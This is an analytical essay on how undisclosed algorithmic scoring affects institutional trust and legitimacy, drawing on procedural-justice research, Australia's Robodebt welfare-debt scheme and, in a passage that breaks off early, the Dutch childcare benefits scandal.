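# Undisclosed algorithmic assessment and the legitimacy of the institutions that use it

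## What research on fair procedures says about voice, notice and explanation

Algorithmic assessment is the use of software to score, rank or flag people so that an institution can decide how to treat them. Welfare agencies use it to select claims to investigate, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, employers to sort job applications, and credit bureaus to estimate whether a borrower will repay. An assessment is undisclosed if nobody has told the person it affects about it, which is often the case.

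Undisclosed assessment can damage trust in the institution behind it, as critics often say it does, but only after people suspect the assessment or it is exposed. Exposure here means discovery through a journalist, a court, a leak or any source other than the institution. A person who has never heard of a score cannot think worse of the agency that computed it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) gives the corporate examples of Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which the public thought were upstanding companies until their misconduct came out.

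An account of the damage must therefore separate what people believe about an institution from what is true of it. Institutional trust is the expectation that an institution will act competently and fairly. Perceived legitimacy is the belief that the institution is entitled to decide and that people ought to obey it. People can hold one belief without the other. For example, a taxpayer may expect the tax office to be clumsy and still think the tax is owed. Normative legitimacy is whether the institution actually has that entitlement. Social licence is informal public acceptance of an activity, such as the use of AI in hospitals, which the public can withdraw even when the activity is legal. Whether a scandal at one agency leads the public to withdraw acceptance of unrelated systems requires separate evidence.

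Three features of a procedure matter most where assessment is hidden. Voice is the chance to give one's side before a decision is made, or to contest it afterwards. Notice is being told that an automated assessment is or has been used. Explanation is being told the reasons for a result, or how the system reaches its results. A bank that tells applicants it scores them but never says how gives notice without explanation.

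Secrecy is also a different fault from error and harsh treatment. Whether or not a score is secret, it can be accurate or wrong, and its consequences can be mild or ruinous. Scandals tend to involve all three faults, which makes it hard to tell which one caused the public anger.

### Control over the process

Procedural justice is how fair people find the way an institution reached a decision, as distinct from the decision itself. Modern research on it began with the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker. Their book *Procedural Justice* (1975) reports laboratory experiments on simplified versions of two kinds of trial: adversary trials, in which opposing lawyers presented the evidence, and inquisitorial trials, in which a single investigator or the judge gathered it.

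Diamond and Zeisel describe the experiments in their 1977 review of the book. In the best known, participants stood accused of business espionage in an invented case. The experimenters led some to believe they were guilty and others to believe they were innocent, and gave the rest no indication. Each participant went through one kind of trial, heard a verdict, and then rated how fair the proceedings were. Both the accused and onlookers favoured the adversary trial. Given a choice among several procedures, students in the United States, England, France and Germany also preferred the adversary one.

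Thibaut and Walker explained the preference in terms of control. They distinguished process control, which is control over the chance to present evidence, from decision control, which is control over the final result. According to Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), later studies found that process control mattered more, and one found that only process control mattered. People seem fairly willing to let a stranger decide as long as they can present their case first.

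A less famous experiment in the book compared the reactions of the accused with those of observers. It separated three elements of the adversary trial: a second lawyer, a lawyer aligned with the client, and a lawyer chosen by the client. Adding each element raised the satisfaction of the accused by about the same amount, but observers responded only to the number of lawyers. If that pattern holds outside the laboratory, the wider public will judge a scoring system by cruder signs than the people it scored will, and a reform that satisfies one group may not satisfy the other.

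Diamond and Zeisel had two main reservations. The participants were students, who may be less willing than other adults to give a third party power over the decision. The inquisitorial trial was also at times close to parody, with a judge who learned the facts only by questioning the parties and stopped when satisfied, whereas real continental courts have opposing lawyers too. The second reservation weakens the book's case for Anglo-American courts, but it matters much less when the findings are applied to algorithmic scoring, which its authors never had in mind. A scoring system that draws on records held elsewhere and never questions the person gives that person even less process control than the inquisitorial trial in the experiment did.

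The psychologist Gerald Leventhal (1980) offered a longer list of six rules for fair procedures: consistency across people and over time, suppression of bias, accuracy, correctability (a way to correct wrong decisions), representation of those affected, and ethicality (agreement with general moral standards). Four studies that measured how people weigh these rules found that they give consistency the most weight. That ought to favour software, because a program applies the same rule to everybody.

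Tyler put both lists to people with real experience of authority. In the spring of 1984 interviewers telephoned a random sample of Chicago residents and completed 1,575 interviews, 63 per cent of those they attempted. Of these respondents, 733 had dealt with the police or the courts in the previous year, and Tyler analysed the answers of 652: 47 per cent had called the police for help, 31 per cent had been through a police stop, and 23 per cent had gone to court. Fairness of procedure had a major influence both on their satisfaction and on their opinion of the authorities. Seven things contributed independently to the judgment that the authorities had acted fairly:

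- how far the authorities were motivated to be fair
- their honesty
- their adherence to ethical principles
- the opportunity for representation
- the quality of the decision
- the opportunity to correct errors
- the absence of bias

The list includes motive and honesty but not consistency, the rule that came first in the earlier studies. Motive and honesty are judgments of character, which are awkward to apply to a program, so people presumably apply them to whoever chose to use it. An agency that conceals its scores gives people reason to doubt its honesty when they find out, even if every score was right.

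However, all 652 respondents knew they had dealt with an authority, so this evidence leaves out people who were assessed without knowing it. A driver whose number plate an officer had checked from a distance, for example, would have had nothing to report. Tyler also set aside 81 people whose contact was too slight to analyse, including some who had reported suspicious behaviour and never learned what the police did about it. Of all the respondents, these were the most like people who are assessed without being told. The laboratory trials have the same limit, because a defendant in a mock trial knows about the trial. The classic research therefore supports a prediction only about how people will react once they find out they have been assessed.

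The early theories take notice for granted and barely discuss it. Explanation entered the field mainly through research on workplaces. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019), which adapts the older vocabulary to software, cites studies in which employees rated layoffs as fairer when the employer explained how it had chosen whom to dismiss. The paper distinguishes explaining the standards a system applies from explaining a particular outcome. It also cautions that an explanation lets people judge the standards, and they may judge them to be bad. A lender, for example, would not gain by disclosing that race was a factor in its loan decisions. In the paper's own experiment with 71 people, one of several on machine decisions, explaining the standards did not by itself raise perceived fairness.

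### Why people want a hearing, and what follows for a machine

Researchers disagree about why voice has its effect. In the instrumental account, which descends from Thibaut and Walker, people want to speak because it may improve the outcome. In the relational account, they want to speak because a hearing shows that the authority regards them as people of standing, even if it doesn't change the outcome. Cropanzano et al. (2001), reviewing research on workplace fairness, add a moral account, in which people care about fair treatment as a matter of principle.

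In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, undergraduates were given a goal for a piece of work. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, when it could not change anything, and some not at all. Students who spoke too late still felt better treated than those who had no say, and those who spoke in time rated the procedure as fairer still. The students' sense of control accounted for only part of the effect, so voice mattered both as a means to a better outcome and for other reasons.

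The two accounts lead to different predictions about decisions made by software. On the instrumental account, a correction form that only a program reads is as good as an interview, as long as what the person enters can change the score. Notice is valuable because it lets people look for mistakes, and explanation because it tells them which mistakes to look for. People would have little reason to object to a hidden score that was accurate and worked in their favour. On the relational account they may well object, because the institution judged them without considering them worth informing. An appeal that a program settles correctly in a second would fix the error but show no regard for the person, unless people see the institution as responsible for the program and credit it with providing the appeal.

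*When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) reports a pair of laboratory studies in which people's motivation to voice a grievance varied with the characteristics of the authority they would bring it to. Those authorities were human, so applying the finding to machines is a guess, but people would probably not be exactly as keen to make their case to a scoring model as to an official.

Because people value even a late hearing, an institution could gain acceptance by inviting comments that cannot affect anything. *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, MacCoun's (2005) review of the field, calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword" in its subtitle. A rise in perceived fairness after an agency adds a comment box to its website is therefore weak evidence that the agency has become fairer.

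### Does fair treatment cause acceptance?

Tyler et al. (2015) argue that police legitimacy develops from, and depends on, officers exercising their authority fairly when they deal with the public. Police reformers have built training programmes on this idea. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep objected in 2017 that most of the supporting evidence is correlational. People who report fair treatment also report more respect for the law and more compliance with it, but this does not establish that treating people more fairly would increase either. Someone who already trusts the police may remember an ordinary traffic stop as courteous, and neighbourhood or upbringing may shape both how people describe their treatment and how they regard the law. The Chicago survey is open to this objection because respondents described their treatment and gave their opinion of the authorities in the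 same interview.

The usual reply is that some experimenters have assigned the procedures themselves, so a participant's earlier opinion of authority could not have determined which one he got. The espionage trials did this, and so did the experiment reported in *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts*. Its 111 male students believed they were charged with wrongdoing and knew they were innocent, and the researchers varied both the type of hearing and the verdict. One objection is that students in a laboratory have little at stake. However, *Procedural Justice in Felony Cases* reanalysed panel data on defendants facing serious criminal charges in three cities, and it also found important effects of fair procedure, alongside effects of the fairness of the outcome. These data are not experimental, but a panel follows the same people over time, which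 at least helps establish the order of events.

This reply is incomplete. Random assignment gives good grounds for thinking that procedure affects how people feel about the case they have just been through, but it is less certain that this feeling carries over to the institution as a whole. *Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice* (1993) describes an experiment designed to settle the direction of cause, and it found no evidence that perceptions of fair procedure influence perceptions of an institution's legitimacy. One null result does not overturn the field, but it bears directly on the argument about hidden assessment, which claims that concealment damages the standing of the whole agency or company as well as annoying the person scored.

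### Three degrees of invisibility

An algorithmic assessment can be secret in several ways, which affect trust differently. A person may not know that the system exists, may know it exists but not how it works, or may know it exists but not that it decided their own case.

*Hidden existence* is the most complete degree of invisibility. People cannot request a hearing about a score, or reasons for it, if they have never heard of it. Stone and Mittelstadt also conclude that consent is impossible here by definition, which rules out one of the standard ways of justifying power over others. Even in criminal courts, where procedure is comparatively formal, many defendants are surprised to learn that an algorithm will influence their sentence, according to *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Purves and Davis, 2022). General notice, such as a public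 list of the systems an agency runs, is enough to end this degree of invisibility.

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after consulting COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis knew the judge had used the program, but he complained of its *hidden logic*: he could not examine its method because the vendor held it as a trade secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence. Purves and Davis point out that hidden logic has several sources. One is trade secrecy, which a legislature could lift. Most people also cannot read code, and some machine-learning systems resist explanation even by experts, which no disclosure rule will change. The people using a system may understand it no better than its subjects do. When a researcher asked a Los Angeles police captain how the department's crime-prediction software worked, he could say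 only that it involved some mathematics he knew nothing about.

The No-Fly List, the American government's register of people it bars from commercial flights, is a well-known example of hidden use. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) recounts its history. The matching program could not tell similar names apart, and it flagged thousands of people, including military veterans and toddlers. Everyone knew the list existed, but the government would not say who was on it and gave no reasons. Rahinah Ibrahim, an architect and academic, was put on the list by mistake in 2004. Officers arrested her, and the government refused to let her back into the country after twenty years of legal residence. A judge established the mistake ten years later. In another case, brought by thirteen citizens, a federal court found a violation of due process and ordered the government to tell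 the plaintiffs whether they were listed.

Disclosing that a system exists, but not whom it has assessed, could lower trust among more people than full secrecy does, at least for a while. A system that nobody has heard of arouses no suspicion until it is exposed. Once people know about it but cannot learn whether it assessed them, anyone with a delayed claim or a failed application has reason to wonder, including people it never assessed. This does not justify full secrecy, but it may explain why institutions find the first step towards openness unrewarding.

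In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that opacity makes a system less legitimate even when its results are correct, because people who cannot follow the reasons for a decision will experience it as arbitrary. Where a full account of every calculation is not feasible, he would accept a published statement of what the system is for and what it will not do, short letters of reasons when much is at stake, and a reliable way to have a decision reviewed. These measures mostly deal with systems whose logic is hidden. People can also learn from a letter of reasons that a system was used, but only if the institution says so in the letter.

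### Legitimacy apart from public belief

Calo and Citron make a case against automated government that, unlike the arguments so far, does not depend on what people come to know. They write about American administrative agencies, for which the Constitution makes little provision. Congress delegates some of its lawmaking power to agencies because the world is too complicated and changes too quickly for a legislature to manage, and courts defer to agencies for much the same reason. An agency's authority therefore rests on its expertise and its capacity for flexible judgment. When it adopts software that its own officials cannot explain, it gives up that expertise. It also loses discretion, because officials can no longer adjust the rules to an unusual case once they are in the code. Congress would then have no more reason to delegate power to the agency than to hire the software vendor directly.

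Calo and Citron's leading example is Arkansas, where in 2016 the Department of Human Services stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled residents needed and had an algorithm set the hours. The system cut the care of an amputee because he had no "foot problems". Severely disabled people spent hours alone without food, medicine or access to a toilet. In court, officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked. Its designers and vendors could not or would not explain it either, and the judge barred its use. The case involves secrecy, error and harsh treatment, but the argument about authority is about the agency's incapacity, and it would stand even if Arkansas had publicly announced the algorithm. Calo and Citron say that fully restoring notice and hearings could still leave an agency without the expertise that justified it.

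Calo and Citron acknowledge that their examples come from lawsuits, so these may be the worst systems in use, or only the ones that somebody managed to challenge. Officials could in principle learn to understand their software and buy systems that leave room for judgment, but Calo and Citron are sceptical after two decades of watching agencies do otherwise. They blame much of this on tight budgets, and want agencies to adopt technology where it adds to expertise rather than replaces it.

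Stone and Mittelstadt reply that expertise does not confer authority. A person may be far better than a friend at managing money, and have only the friend's interests at heart, without gaining any right to run the friend's finances. Legitimacy concerns who may hold power, which competence in using it does not settle. For high-stakes systems, they place cautious hope in democratic authorisation, in which citizens have equal influence over the decision to grant the power. Their point is sound, but part of Calo and Citron's argument still holds, because Stone and Mittelstadt accept that power can come with limits on its use and that breaching those limits makes its use illegitimate. If a legislature empowered an agency on the understanding that experts would exercise judgment, losing those experts can undermine the grant of power, even though expertise alone could never have created it.

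The legal scholar Coglianese thinks algorithms may make government more accurate and may even be more faithful agents of democratic institutions than human officials. But he worries that an automated state will lack empathy, which is close to what the relational account of voice would predict. In any case, the argument from expertise applies only to public agencies. The power of an employer or a credit bureau never depended on Congress needing its expert judgment, so the case against hidden scoring by companies has to rest on other grounds.

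Purves and Davis make an argument about police and courts that applies more widely. They distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which makes that attitude fitting. On their account, a fully trustworthy institution meets three conditions. It is competent at what people rely on it to do, its rules and incentives make it respond to that reliance by design rather than luck, and it gives people adequate reason to believe both of these things. A teacher who marks essays impartially but returns them without comments meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the students cannot tell careful marking from arbitrary marking.

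An opaque algorithm can put a police department in that teacher's position even if the algorithm is fair and more accurate than an officer would be. This partly answers the puzzle about trust and secrecy, because a hidden assessment can leave public trust unchanged even though the institution no longer gives people grounds for it. Purves and Davis connect trustworthiness to both senses of legitimacy. When people see an institution as untrustworthy, they see it as less legitimate, obey it less and ask it for help less often. Purves and Davis argue that untrustworthiness also weakens normative legitimacy, because on each of the main philosophical theories a claim to coerce others depends partly on being trustworthy. A corrupt institution could keep the public's confidence by deceiving people about its motives and operations, so they conclude that legitimacy cannot consist only of public confidence.

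Purves and Davis's claim about behaviour relies on Tyler's research, so it is open to the same doubts about cause. It also describes a feedback loop in which a police department that loses trust hears from fewer witnesses and victims, solves fewer crimes, and so becomes less competent and gives people better reason to distrust it. Their philosophical claim does not need the survey evidence, but one can ask how much it proves, since many institutions give the public little evidence of their competence. Few people, for example, understand the MRI scanner their hospital uses. Purves and Davis answer that fair treatment is part of what courts and police are for, and that due process gives a person judged by them a special claim to understand the judgment. This answer is convincing for a prison sentence, fairly convincing for a decision to cut off someone's benefits, and weaker for a rejected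 job application.

They also observe that some groups are more suspicious than others to begin with. In a poll they cite, 48 per cent of African Americans said they had little or no confidence that their local police would treat Black and white people equally, compared with 12 per cent of white respondents. For people who already expect unfair treatment, a refusal to explain how the police use an algorithm can be reason enough for distrust, even if journalists have uncovered nothing.

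## Robodebt: automated welfare debts in Australia

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated scheme the Australian government used to try to recover overpaid welfare benefits between July 2015 and November 2019. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) found that the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of them owed far less than the government claimed, or nothing.

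Unlike people with a credit score they don't know about, most people assessed under Robodebt learned of the scheme from a letter asking them for information or money. But they could not find out how the government had calculated the sum, and for years the public did not know that officials had received legal advice against the method. Much of this came out only through the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes.

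### From a tax record to a debt

People on Australian benefits reported their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the government's benefits office, which paid them less in the fortnights when they earned more. This was meant to help people when they needed it, so someone with no work in one fortnight could claim even after earning well the month before.

The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had compared these reports with tax records for years. According to the Royal Commission's report, a mismatch used to be only a reason to investigate further. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient first and asking the employer for detailed pay records if that did not resolve the mismatch. Under Robodebt, the department set out to review 866,857 past mismatches with as little staff time as possible. The government expected the budget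 package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through these reviews.

The new process had five steps:

1. Software compared the pay that employers had reported to the tax office with the income the person had reported to Centrelink.
2. If the two differed, the system sent the person a letter asking them to confirm or correct the tax office's figure by a deadline.
3. If the person did not reply, agreed with the figure or could not document a different one, the software divided the pay equally among the fortnights of the period the employer had given. This was often a full year of 26 fortnights.
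4. The software recalculated the person's benefit from this assumed income and treated any excess payment as a debt.
5. The department demanded the money, often with a 10 per cent penalty. It could deduct the debt from current benefits, take the person's tax refund or send in debt collectors.

The third step, known as income averaging, produced the false debts. Suppose a person earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on benefits with no pay. The year's pay is A$26,000, which averaging turns into A$1,000 in every fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. (The real thresholds varied, and these figures are only for illustration.)

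| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Pay per fortnight after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | No benefit claimed | A$0 |
| Reduction calculated from averaged pay | No benefit claimed | A$450 |

The assumed pay exceeds the threshold by A$900, and the A$450 is half of that excess. Over 13 fortnights, the A$450 adds up to a debt of A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty, none of which the person owes.

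In this example, the employer correctly reported the pay for the year, and the recipient correctly reported no income while on benefits. If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the software would have assigned all the pay to the first 13 fortnights and found no debt. However, employers were free to give the whole financial year instead. Exact dates would not have protected a casual worker who had many shifts in one fortnight and none in the next.

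The Robodebt software applied fixed rules that officials had chosen. It did not use machine learning to find patterns in past cases or predict who was likely to have cheated. The government had hoped to use artificial intelligence, according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, but Data61, the data science arm of the national science agency, warned that the data might not be good enough.

Anyone at the department who knew the averaging rule could have explained it in one sentence, so the complexity of the software cannot excuse the department's failure to explain it.

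### What the letters left out

In its first letter, the department told people that the tax office's information differed from theirs, and that if they did not respond, it would rely on the tax office's figures, which might leave them with a debt. The department did not tell them that it would spread their pay evenly across the period.

As a result, even an honest and prompt reply could lead to a wrong debt. The person in the example might log on, see the employer's name and a correct annual total of A$26,000, and confirm it. The Commission found that people who did this had no warning that the department would use their answer to create a debt by averaging. The later debt notices did not explain the calculation either. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023) pointed out that people therefore could not tell whether a debt was wrong or unlawful, and had great difficulty challenging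 it.

Some people never received a notice. The department wrote to the addresses it had on file, but the debts went back years and many former recipients had moved. In its 2015 trials, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact. The department averaged the pay of people who did not respond, so it could have foreseen that it would do this to most of those it wrote to. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged pay against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

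Deanna Amato, a 34-year-old local government employee, was one of the people who did not receive Centrelink's letters. The agency wrote to her repeatedly at an old address, according to a 2019 news report archived by the AI Incident Database. She discovered the alleged debt of about A$2,900 in January 2019, when the government took her tax refund of about A$1,700. The assessment was undisclosed to her until the money had gone, even though the department could cite its letters as proof that it had told her.

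### Chances to object that changed little

In principle, recipients could correct the income figure online before the department raised a debt, and could ask for a review afterwards.

The online stage put the burden of proof on recipients. Staff had once asked employers for records, but now recipients had to find the payslips themselves. These could be from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep them for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some recipients did not want a former boss to know they had claimed benefits. The website sometimes failed, and no one had tested its screens on users before the launch.

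It was also hard to reach a person. To push people online, staff left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters, and the department told compliance officers to send callers back to the website. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them during the online phase.

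Recipients had little process control at this stage. They could enter evidence, but they did not know what it had to disprove. A person who believes the dispute is about annual pay will send proof of annual pay, which does not show that they were paid in only half of the fortnights.

The second chance, a review, worked better for the people who used it. The debt letters told people they could seek one, and some took their cases to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. By 30 May 2017 the tribunal had rejected averaging as proof of a debt in about 29 decisions. The department corrected those cases as the tribunal directed but kept using averaging for everyone else. It did not appeal, which would have risked a ruling that applied to all the debts. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not learn that the argument had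 succeeded.

The department tried the same tactic in the Federal Court in 2019. When a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt, it recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case. It also cut Amato's debt to A$1.48 after she sued, but her case continued. She had little left to gain if she wanted a hearing only for its outcome. *Court finds robodebt unlawful*, in Information Age, quotes her as saying after the ruling, "I've proven my innocence", which suggests that her standing mattered to her as well as the money. But her lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid had brought the case as a test for others, so its continuation is not clear evidence of her own motives.

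The department corrected individual decisions while protecting the faulty rule that had produced them. For automated systems, Leventhal's rule of correctability should therefore require a way to correct the decision rule as well as individual decisions. A person who won at the tribunal could reasonably have concluded that the procedure worked, which is another reason to be careful about using successful complainants' satisfaction to measure fairness.

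### What officials concealed

In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the legislation would need to change. By March the officials drafting the Cabinet proposal had removed this warning and any mention of averaging, and had written, falsely, that the way of assessing income would not change. The Commission observed that openly asking Parliament for the change would have meant altering people's entitlements retrospectively, and would certainly have met opposition.

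The scheme's errors became public soon after the department began sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016. By December and January, newspapers and social media carried many accounts of plainly wrong debts, along with a report of a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare groups, wrote to the responsible minister in December and explained how averaging produced the errors.

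The government kept the scheme for almost three more years. Ministers attacked its critics in the media and insisted that the system had not changed. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme, officials first gave him a new opinion in favour of averaging and withheld the 2014 advice. When he pressed them, they handed over the older advice with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. He reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts from the information available, and ministers used his report to answer critics. In August 2018 a law firm drafted advice that averaging was not permissible, but the advice was never finalised.

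Secrecy about the calculation and secrecy about its legality had different effects. Once welfare groups had worked out the calculation, the public could see that it was unfair, but officials protected the government's claim that it was lawful by concealing the legal advice. A rule requiring the department to publish its algorithm would have revealed the calculation but not the advice.

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on such data. Eight days later, in Amato's case, it consented to a declaration that her debt was invalid. It also conceded that the penalty and the seizure of her tax refund were unlawful, as reported in The Canberra Times' *Irrational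 government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*. In 2020 the government promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the rest.

When Murphy approved a settlement of A$112 million in 2021, he called the scheme a "shameful chapter" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. He wrote that one should usually choose a blunder over a conspiracy as the explanation. Two years later the Royal Commission, which could compel the government to produce documents, reported dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Its preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), also criticised the Ombudsman, the tribunal and other watchdogs as ineffective.

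The new documents reopened the class action. In a second settlement, signed in September 2025, the government agreed to pay A$475 million in compensation and up to A$73.5 million in legal and administrative costs, on top of the earlier A$112 million. Beach (2026) approved the settlement on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. It covers a new claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Because the parties settled, no court has decided that claim. The settlement also covers people who suffered psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a false debt had materially contributed to the death.

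### Testimony about harm and evidence about trust

People who objected to the first settlement described financial hardship, anxiety and suicidal thoughts, and many told the court they were ashamed of being branded welfare cheats. One mother wrote that her son had killed himself after the government demanded a debt she says he did not owe. The Commission concluded that the scheme had made many people feel like criminals.

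Many such people probably lost trust in the government, but this is an inference. Bill Shorten, the minister for government services when the Commission reported, told The New Daily (2023) that the scheme had broken a "sacred trust" between citizens and government. That is a moral judgment by a politician whose party was in opposition while the scheme ran, not a measurement of trust.

The testimony is limited evidence about institutional trust. Only 680 of about 648,000 class action members filed objections, and they were probably not typical of the rest. They were responding to a proposed settlement, and nobody had recorded what they thought of Centrelink before the debt letters came. Most importantly, people with false debts faced an unexplained calculation, an unlawful demand and harsh collection together, so it is impossible to tell from their distress how much of any lost trust came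 from the secrecy.

The class action records could help separate the effects of error and secrecy on trust in Centrelink. About 202,000 class members stood to receive nothing from the first settlement, largely because the department had eventually calculated their debts from payslips, bank statements and similar records, which Murphy treated as accurate. These people had received the same kind of letter and faced the same website, but their final debts did not depend on averaging. If a survey found that they trusted Centrelink much less than recipients who had never had a letter, error alone could not explain the difference. If only people with false debts had lost trust, secrecy would look less important.

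Even that comparison would give at best a rough idea of how much each fault contributed. People who kept old payslips may differ from those who did not, and some of the 202,000 had first received an averaged debt that the department later recalculated. By 2017, all of them could also have read about other people's false debts.

The courts have mainly compensated people for false debts. The second settlement still pays nothing to people whose debts never involved averaging, even if the department explained itself poorly to them. This reflects what the law recognises as a loss, which may differ from what people themselves consider an injury.

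Secrecy probably did most of its damage by allowing the other faults to continue, though this is inferred from the sequence of events, not measured. Recipients who knew that the department had assumed equal pay in every fortnight could often have spotted the mistake at once, and Parliament could have stopped the scheme in 2015 if it had known about the legal advice. But even if fully disclosed, Robodebt would have been unlawful and would have sent debt collectors after unemployed people.

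### New rules for automated decisions

The Commission recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automation in public services. Under it, people would have a clear route to a review, departments would explain on their websites in plain language that they automate decisions and how the process works, and independent experts could inspect the rules and algorithms. A new or existing body would monitor and audit the systems. The Commission also addressed faults that had little to do with software, recommending telephone and face-to-face contact, a general stop to debt recovery while a person disputes the debt, and publication of tribunal decisions that raise important points of law.

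The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle, but has been slow to develop the general framework for automated decision-making. The Attorney-General's Department held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025. Pollock (2026), in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, reported that in July 2026 the government named such a framework as one of its AI safety priorities and put the Attorney-General in charge of it.

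Australia has made more progress on legal authority. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for officials who prepare legislation, states that a system needs express authority in legislation to make an administrative decision under an Act. This would make it harder to automate decisions without Parliament noticing. It would not by itself have prevented Robodebt, because a law that lets a computer make decisions does not make it lawful to base them on a false assumption about income.

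On 7 September 2026 the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced a bill of her own. According to OPAX's summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to assess the risks before automating significant decisions, notify the people affected and give them a meaningful explanation. Officials would need the power to override high-risk systems, and a public register would list the systems in use. In an earlier policy paper, *Automated Decision-Making in Government* (2026), Chaney predicted that such a framework would build community trust in automation. That is plausible, but Robodebt does not test the prediction, because the department never gave people proper notice and reasons.

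Terry Carney, a legal scholar whose criticism of averaging had influenced one of the tribunal's rulings, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that recent and proposed reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper structural causes. The scheme's history partly supports him, since officials already had legal advice and tribunal rulings against averaging and disregarded both in pursuit of savings.

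### Is a line in a privacy policy notice?

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. This new duty extends well beyond welfare and applies to both federal agencies and companies. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that it covers decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, where a computer program uses personal information to make the decision or to do something substantially and directly related to making it.

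The definition is broad enough to include a scheme like Robodebt. It covers fixed rules and even spreadsheets with automatic formulas, and it can apply when a person makes the final decision based on a program's recommendation. The policy must list the kinds of personal information the program uses and the kinds of decisions involved. The privacy regulator expects the description to be meaningful to ordinary readers, but an organisation does not generally have to reveal exactly how its algorithm works. The duty also does not create a general right to have a human review the decision.

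In 2016 the department could probably have met these requirements by writing that it used software to compare reported income with tax records and identify overpayments. That statement would have been true, but a recipient who found it would still not have known that the software assumed equal pay in every fortnight, or that it had already assessed their file.

Such a line is only general notice, and it mostly reaches people who look for it. Robodebt's first letters were more specific, naming the recipient and the disputed income, but they still left out information that people needed.

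General disclosure may be more useful to people who act on behalf of others. Welfare groups worked out the problem with averaging within about three months of the full launch, but by then the people they served were already receiving wrong debts. A published description could have prompted these groups to ask how the software calculated overpayments before the department sent the first letter. The notice and explanation in Chaney's bill would be more useful to the recipient. If the debt notice in the worked example had stated that the department divided A$26,000 by 26, the person could have replied that they had no pay for half the year.

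## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), the tax authority treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters in the years up to 2019, often over small mistakes in their paperwork. It stopped their childcare benefit and ordered them to repay sums that could reach tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

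Like Robodebt, the scandal involved secrecy, error and harsh treatment. But while Robodebt's software calculated the debts, the Dutch software, the risk classification model, only scored claims and selected some for an official to check. The official then decided what the parent was entitled to, so it is possible to ask how much of the harm came from the model and how much from the people and laws around it.

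The benefit pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), it covers up to 96 per cent of the cost for families on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes. The benefits office, then part of the tax authority, pays in advance and settles the exact amount afterwards, so some parents always have to pay something back.

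### How the model picked claims

The office used the model from April 2013 to November 2019, for housing benefit as well as childcare benefit. The finance ministry explained how it worked in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Staff gave the software thousands of past claims that officials had found to be correct or incorrect. The software compared these claims on a range of characteristics and gave the most weight to the characteristics that best separated correct claims from incorrect ones.

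Every month, before the office paid out, the model gave each new or changed claim a score between 0 and 1. Claims scored higher the more they resembled past incorrect ones. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of claims scored below 0.2. Officials checked the highest-scoring claims first, and the number they checked depended on how many staff were free that month.

For childcare claims, the characteristics included income, existing benefit debts, whether the parent had a partner, the number of children, the type of childcare and its distance from home. Paying only a small share of the childcare costs often counted heavily, because officials had found more errors among parents who did so. These were mostly poorer parents, since the state covered nearly all of their costs.

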